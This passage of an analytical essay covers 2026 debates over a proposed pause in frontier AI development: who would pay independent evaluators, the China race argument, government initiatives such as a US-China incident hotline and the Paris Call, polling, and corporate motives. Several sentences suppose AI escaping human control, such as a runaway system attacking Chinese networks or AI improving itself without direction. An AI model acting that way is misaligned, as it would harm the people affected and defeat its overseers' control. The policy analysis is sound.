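Karpf also asks who would pay the evaluators. Anthropic has advertised entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. He argues that evaluators who worked alongside Anthropic's staff and had the same skills, but earned a fifth as much, would eventually apply to join the company. If they earned the same, the money might come from people with a stake in Anthropic's success. Karpf cites another critic, SE Gyges, who argues that METR is too small and not independent enough, and that Anthropic could withdraw any authority it gave METR.

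This is a serious objection to a voluntary scheme, but it is less damaging to the plan as a whole, because Amodei called in September for governments to require other companies to match Anthropic's commitment, and in November he included evaluators in his proposed law. A law could stop a company from dismissing evaluators who found something embarrassing, though it would not by itself stop them from hoping for a job there. Karpf would also still object to letting AI companies decide what the law should contain.

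### Whether slowing down helps China

Trump dismissed the proposal on 13 September, the day after the essay appeared. At his golf resort in Doonbeg, Ireland, he said that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*, 2026). He attributed the warnings to unnamed "negative forces" and acknowledged that some regulation was needed but did not say what (PBS News, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, 2026). The next day he claimed that all the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT" (CBS News, *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders*, 2026). His allies also called the companies' concerns overblown or self-serving, and Congress was divided (Garekar, *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, 2026).

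Trump's main argument was that the push for a slowdown was a conspiracy that benefits China, while Chinese state media called it an American strategy to contain China (Hsiao 2026, *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China*). European governments said that halting AI was not an option, although Amodei had not proposed a halt.

The American and Chinese complaints seem contradictory because they apply to different versions of the plan. China would gain if only American companies slowed down. If both countries' companies slowed down by the same amount, the United States would keep its lead, which Amodei presents as an advantage of his plan. He also wants to keep restricting exports of advanced chips to China while seeking its cooperation on safety. A Chinese official could reasonably see this as a request for China to stay behind.

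Without China's agreement, pacing by democracies can add only about as much time as the United States is ahead, unless export controls slow China too. Suppose American companies are 12 months ahead and normally need 12 months to produce each new generation of AI. If they take 18 months instead and China continues at its old speed, their lead falls to six months after one generation and disappears after two. Amodei hopes for an extra year or two, which would require a lead at least that long, effective export controls or an agreement with China.

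The argument about China is therefore a strong objection to a long slowdown by one side, but a weak objection to a short one. Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to hold China back. Aschenbrenner supports racing, but he also wanted to use part of an American lead for safety.

Some critics think Amodei concedes too much to the idea of a race with China. Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, accuses him of encouraging an AI cold war and notes that he told CBS News he has "a hawkish position on China". Export controls may gain time, but they may also persuade Chinese leaders that they must catch up, and it is hard to know which effect is larger.

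An agreement might not need much goodwill. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, proposes shared warning signs and brakes that both countries can enforce. The proposal is a practical counterpart to Katzke and Futerman's argument that even imperfect inspections could sustain restraint.

### What governments did next

Despite his remarks, Trump's government moved around the time of Xi Jinping's state visit in September to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement, came on 29 September. Amodei welcomed the hotline and wrote that the accord advocated industry-wide steps similar to Anthropic's use of embedded evaluators.

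Other governments and the United Nations followed in November. Six countries (including France and Canada) and ten companies (including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft) signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. The Next Web reported, in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, that signatories promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents. They set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

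On 23 November UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*. A week later British prime minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. In a statement from his office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. Britain will chair the G20 group of large economies in 2027 and plans to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI.

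| Initiative | Effect on loss of control | Effect on competition |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Encourages companies to let outsiders examine their work | Small, because a company under pressure can ignore a voluntary accord |
| US-China hotline | Lets each country warn the other about an incident | Could stop a misunderstanding from becoming a conflict, but does not slow development |
| Paris Call | Encourages outside testing and shared alerts | Small, because it has no common limits and the two leading countries are absent |
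| Guterres's appeal | Would add independent oversight | Possibly large, if rival countries accept the same rules |
| Burnham's appeal | Would commit countries to human oversight and independent checks | Some, if the United States and China both join |

Most of these initiatives aim to keep AI under human control. Governments can endorse human oversight without giving up an advantage, whereas a limit on the speed of development would require each to accept that it might not win. The hotline is the clearest attempt to deal with rivalry between states, but its scope is narrow. If a runaway American system attacked Chinese networks, a quick and credible explanation might persuade Chinese leaders that it was an accident. That explanation would be much less persuasive if they already believed the United States was racing for a decisive advantage.

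### What the public is worried about

*Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, found that 64% of US adults held that view, including majorities of both parties, while 8% thought development was too slow. In a Quinnipiac poll from September, 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Our World in Data cites the Quinnipiac result in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI*, which compares five surveys and finds more negative than positive views in each.

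Neither question separates loss of control from the race. People might think AI is developing too fast because they fear for their jobs, distrust the companies or expect a machine takeover. Someone who fears for human survival might be thinking of a misaligned system, a war between countries using obedient AI, or a terrorist with a biological weapon. The AP-NORC result is some evidence of support for a slower pace, but people who say "too fast" may not want their own country to slow down while China continues.

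Pollsters could measure concern about each danger separately by adding two questions. They could ask how worried people would be if a single, careful organisation were building advanced AI with no competitors. They could also ask how worried people would be if companies and countries were racing to build AI that always did what its owners told it. The answers would show what the public fears, but not how large either danger is.

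### Whether warnings about control serve the companies

Many critics suspect that AI companies warn about their products because the warnings are good for business, partly by making the products seem impressive. Trent calls existential risk Anthropic's marketing department and says the word "frontier" works like a moat, protecting the companies already ahead. Karpf points out that Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei published his essay, and that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the sale. Karpf also thinks all of Amodei's proposals would benefit Anthropic, for instance by requiring competitors to adopt tests it already runs.

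A slowdown might also save companies money. In *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, Albergotti (2026) suggests that spending billions on a race for the biggest models may be a poor sales pitch. If each company spends heavily only because the others do, an agreed slowdown would suit all of them, whatever they think about safety.

Coxon's resignation is the best evidence against the claim that the fear is an act. Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026) reports that he left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested. He said he no longer had anything to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". In his resignation posts, he insisted that the warnings were not a marketing stunt and that executives and senior researchers tend to sound calmer in the press than in private. Giving up the shares shows that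 he meant what he said, though he could still be mistaken.

Anthropic's policy positions are mixed evidence on whether it only wants protection from competitors. A company with that aim would probably welcome a single federal law that overrode stricter state laws and shielded it from lawsuits, but Amodei opposes both the override and the shield. He also says Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when that goes against its own interests, and sometimes does not.

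The companies' motives matter more for judging their remedies than for judging the danger. Anthropic's interest in a particular testing rule is a good reason to let someone else draft it, but a poor reason to conclude that AI is easy to control. The attack on Hugging Face happened regardless of who profits from talking about it, and investigators outside OpenAI examined the records. Companies also benefit from fear of the race. Technology companies have long cited competition with China when arguing against regulation, so anyone who discounts warnings about loss of control because companies benefit from them should equally discount the claim that America must not slow down.
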